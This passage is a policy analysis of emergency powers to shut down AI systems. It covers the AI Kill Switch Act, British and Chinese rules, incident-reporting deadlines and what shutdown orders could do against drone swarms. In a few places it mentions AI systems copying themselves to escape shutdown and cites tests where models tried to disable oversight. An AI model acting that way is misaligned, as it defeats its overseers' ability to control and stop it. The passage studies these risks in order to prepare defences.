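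A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The maximum fine for one day equals about two weeks' revenue from the system for the smallest company covered, but only three and a half hours' revenue for a company earning a hundred times as much. The department might therefore need a court order to make the largest companies comply, and the bill allows it to ask the Attorney General to seek one.

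At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu had gained influence, because House Democrats, who take control in January, had elected him to their fourth-ranking post. He wants Congress to pass the bill before then. If it doesn't, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it.

### British and Chinese measures

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in September 2025 that Britain's emergency laws were poorly suited to an AI crisis. It wanted the government to have emergency powers to make AI companies share information and to restrict public access to a model.

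Britain's broadest emergency power comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can use it to make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, provided the need is urgent and they cannot safely rely on existing law. The regulations end after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they might hesitate to use it for an AI incident whose cause was still unclear.

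The British Act has an advantage over the American bill because it depends on the threatened harm and not on the technology, so it could apply to an attack by robots with any software or none. Emergency regulations can also let officials confiscate or destroy property, which could include the robots. However, American companies run many of the leading AI models, and a British minister can't readily enforce an order against a data centre in Virginia.

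China has focused on telling companies how to prepare. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including model tampering and AI-generated cyberattacks, and four levels of severity.

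The guidelines follow the four phases Chinese law uses for other emergencies: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Under them, an AI provider should prepare in advance, monitor its model's inputs and outputs, act quickly once it identifies an emergency, and assess its response afterwards. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparations for a catastrophe remain underdeveloped. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safeguards for each level of dangerous capability.

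A case from early 2026 better shows what Chinese authorities do in practice. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. Officials warned that it might misunderstand its users and delete important data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Open-source software has no single supplier to shut down, so they restricted the users they could most easily command. Such restrictions may work for office software, but an attacker would ignore them.

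### Reporting incidents and preparing for them

An official who can order a shutdown still has to find out that something is wrong, and the proposals and laws differ widely on how soon a company must report an incident.

| Measure | What a company must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | 15 days | Bill in committee |
| Ortega's proposal | An event that weakens the company's safety argument | 24 hours | Proposal |
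| California's SB 53 | An incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the 24-hour reporting deadline, modeled on deadlines in industries where an accident could kill thousands. American nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must report an escaped organism within 24 hours.

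A short reporting deadline would not have helped much in the Hugging Face case, because the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI did not find the stolen credentials until 20 July. A 24-hour rule would have required a report by 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, and the Kill Switch Act would have allowed it to wait until 4 August.

Ortega's definition of an incident may therefore matter more than his deadline. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. It would then have to report any event that weakened one of its claims, even if nobody was hurt. For example, a company that had claimed its model could not help a novice attack critical infrastructure would have to tell the government if it found someone using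 the model to attack an electricity substation. The government could then coordinate the response.

The same rule could give warning of a swarm. If a company had claimed that its model could not help an amateur coordinate armed drones, and then caught a customer using it to do so, it would have to report this even if no drone had taken off. Ortega admits that companies would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that an agency review each case. His proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would not have required OpenAI to report the unusual activity its monitoring tool flagged on 27 June.

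Congress could also weaken the state rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, counts losing control of a model as a "critical safety incident", but as introduced it would bar states from imposing new reporting duties. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws. Lieu says he would reject a federal standard that barred states from setting stricter rules.

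After a problem is reported, someone has to decide whether it is an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found no clear threshold for this and no consensus on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that developers set and rehearse rules for when to escalate a problem, and that governments track computing resources. It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

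*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, urges the government to know what advanced AI can do, be able to change policy quickly, and be ready to contain an incident. Its suggestions include legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, contingency plans, and regular exercises with the companies whose help the government would need. Exercises for robot emergencies should include the manufacturers, because the players in RAND's simulated crisis did not know which machines to shut down.

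Egan and colleagues also want a permanent board to investigate AI incidents, since it may often be unclear whether AI was involved. The closest precedent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, completed only three major investigations. Its members were part-time, it could not compel companies to hand over information, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The new board would have full-time members and the power to demand evidence. Both would help after a robot attack, when investigators might have to work out whether a swarm's owner, a hijacker or an AI system controlled it.

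### What a shutdown order could do to a swarm

A shutdown order works only if the robots depend on software that the recipient can switch off. The table shows how this applies to the three routes to a dangerous swarm.

| Route | Where the controlling software runs | What an order could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built swarm | On the drones | Nothing once they have launched |
| Purpose-built swarm with a rented AI model as planner | On an AI company's servers | Stop new plans, though the drones may finish the old one |
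| Fleet hijacked through its maker's servers | On the maker's servers | Shut the intruder out |
| Fleet hijacked by infection from robot to robot | On the robots | Very little, because someone must disconnect or repair each robot |
| AI system acting without authorisation | On its developer's servers | Stop new commands, unless the system has copied itself elsewhere |
| AI system built on an openly released model | On any suitable computer | Nothing until someone finds the computer |

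Emergency powers over AI systems can help against a purpose-built swarm only before it launches. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend a particular account that they or the Secretary considered a risk. That could interrupt an attacker who was still using a commercial model to write control software. Once the software is on the drones, as in the GenSwarm experiments, they no longer depend on the model. An attacker could also avoid suspension by downloading an open model.

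A manufacturer can sometimes stop the hijacking of a fleet by changing its servers, as DJI did to keep outsiders from reaching its vacuum cleaners. A government order to do this could have worked, but the Kill Switch Act would not have allowed one, because the Act applies only to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. Disconnecting Unitree's servers would not have stopped an infection that used the flaw in its robots to spread over Bluetooth.

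The Kill Switch Act suits a case where an AI system running on its developer's own servers directs robots without permission, but even then the order applies only to the developer. If the system had copied itself to rented computers elsewhere, the government would need the firms that own those computers to act. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these firms watch for rogue copies and cut off their access to hardware, but the bill gives the Secretary no clear power to order a firm that only rents out computers to do so.

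None of the main texts was written with robots in mind. The Kill Switch Act never mentions robots or drones, but its definition of an AI system includes "hardware" that operates autonomously using AI, so a humanoid robot controlled by a leading commercial model might count. The Secretary could then order the AI company to stop the model, but might have no power to make the robot's manufacturer stop the robot safely. This matters if the robot is carrying something down a staircase when the model stops. Most drone software would fall far below the computing threshold.

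The Chinese guidelines address generative AI services, and Gladstone's summary discusses advanced AI in general. Chatham House, a British policy institute, is more relevant to swarms because it names autonomous military systems as a possible cause of an AI emergency. It wants international organisations to prepare procedures they can activate without first negotiating a treaty. For example, a UN technology office could write a protocol for incidents that cross borders. This would help if robots in several countries shared a hijacked server, though governments would still need other means to disable the machines.

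### Objections to shutdown powers

Some critics fear that a government would abuse the power, and the bill's text gives some basis for this worry. Almost any unintended goal could count as an incident, the official who gives an order also decides the first appeal, and orders have no expiry date. But Charles (2026) overstates the risk when he warns in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The Secretary must find that an incident has occurred, report to Congress and face court review. A time limit on orders, like the British 30 days, would make it harder for a minister to keep a political opponent's or disfavoured company's system offline after the danger had passed.

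A shutdown could also do more harm than the incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses relying on a model would lose it without warning. So would hospitals and power companies that rely on it. However, the bill also allows milder steps, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability. When the department writes its rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to have a way to move users to a backup or an earlier version.

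However, those duties apply to the rules and not expressly to an emergency order. An order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the bill does not require the Secretary to weigh the incident against the damage that a shutdown would cause. Adding that requirement would be a small change, and it could matter a great deal with robots, because machines that stop suddenly can block a road or drop what they are holding.

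Another difficulty is that a dangerous ability rarely stays with one company. Anthropic and the Trump administration first tried to restrict access to Mythos, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that experts soon realised other companies, including some in China, already had similar abilities or would soon have them. Switching off one model can still stop an AI system that is acting on its own, but it does much less against a human attacker, who can quickly move to another model.

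A kill switch might also make people careless. Beall replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that companies that can reliably stop their systems will be able to use them in more demanding settings. His argument holds only if the switch works, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, notes that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers. Gruetzemacher (2026) therefore plans for the period after control has failed. His framework combines containing and neutralising the system with strengthening infrastructure and institutions so that society can withstand the damage if containment takes too long.

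Regular tests would reduce the danger of false confidence more cheaply. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut a system down, but the only shutdown check it expressly requires of the department comes after an emergency order. Unless the department's rules added drills, a company might first try its switch at full scale during a crisis, with robots already moving and hospitals among its customers.
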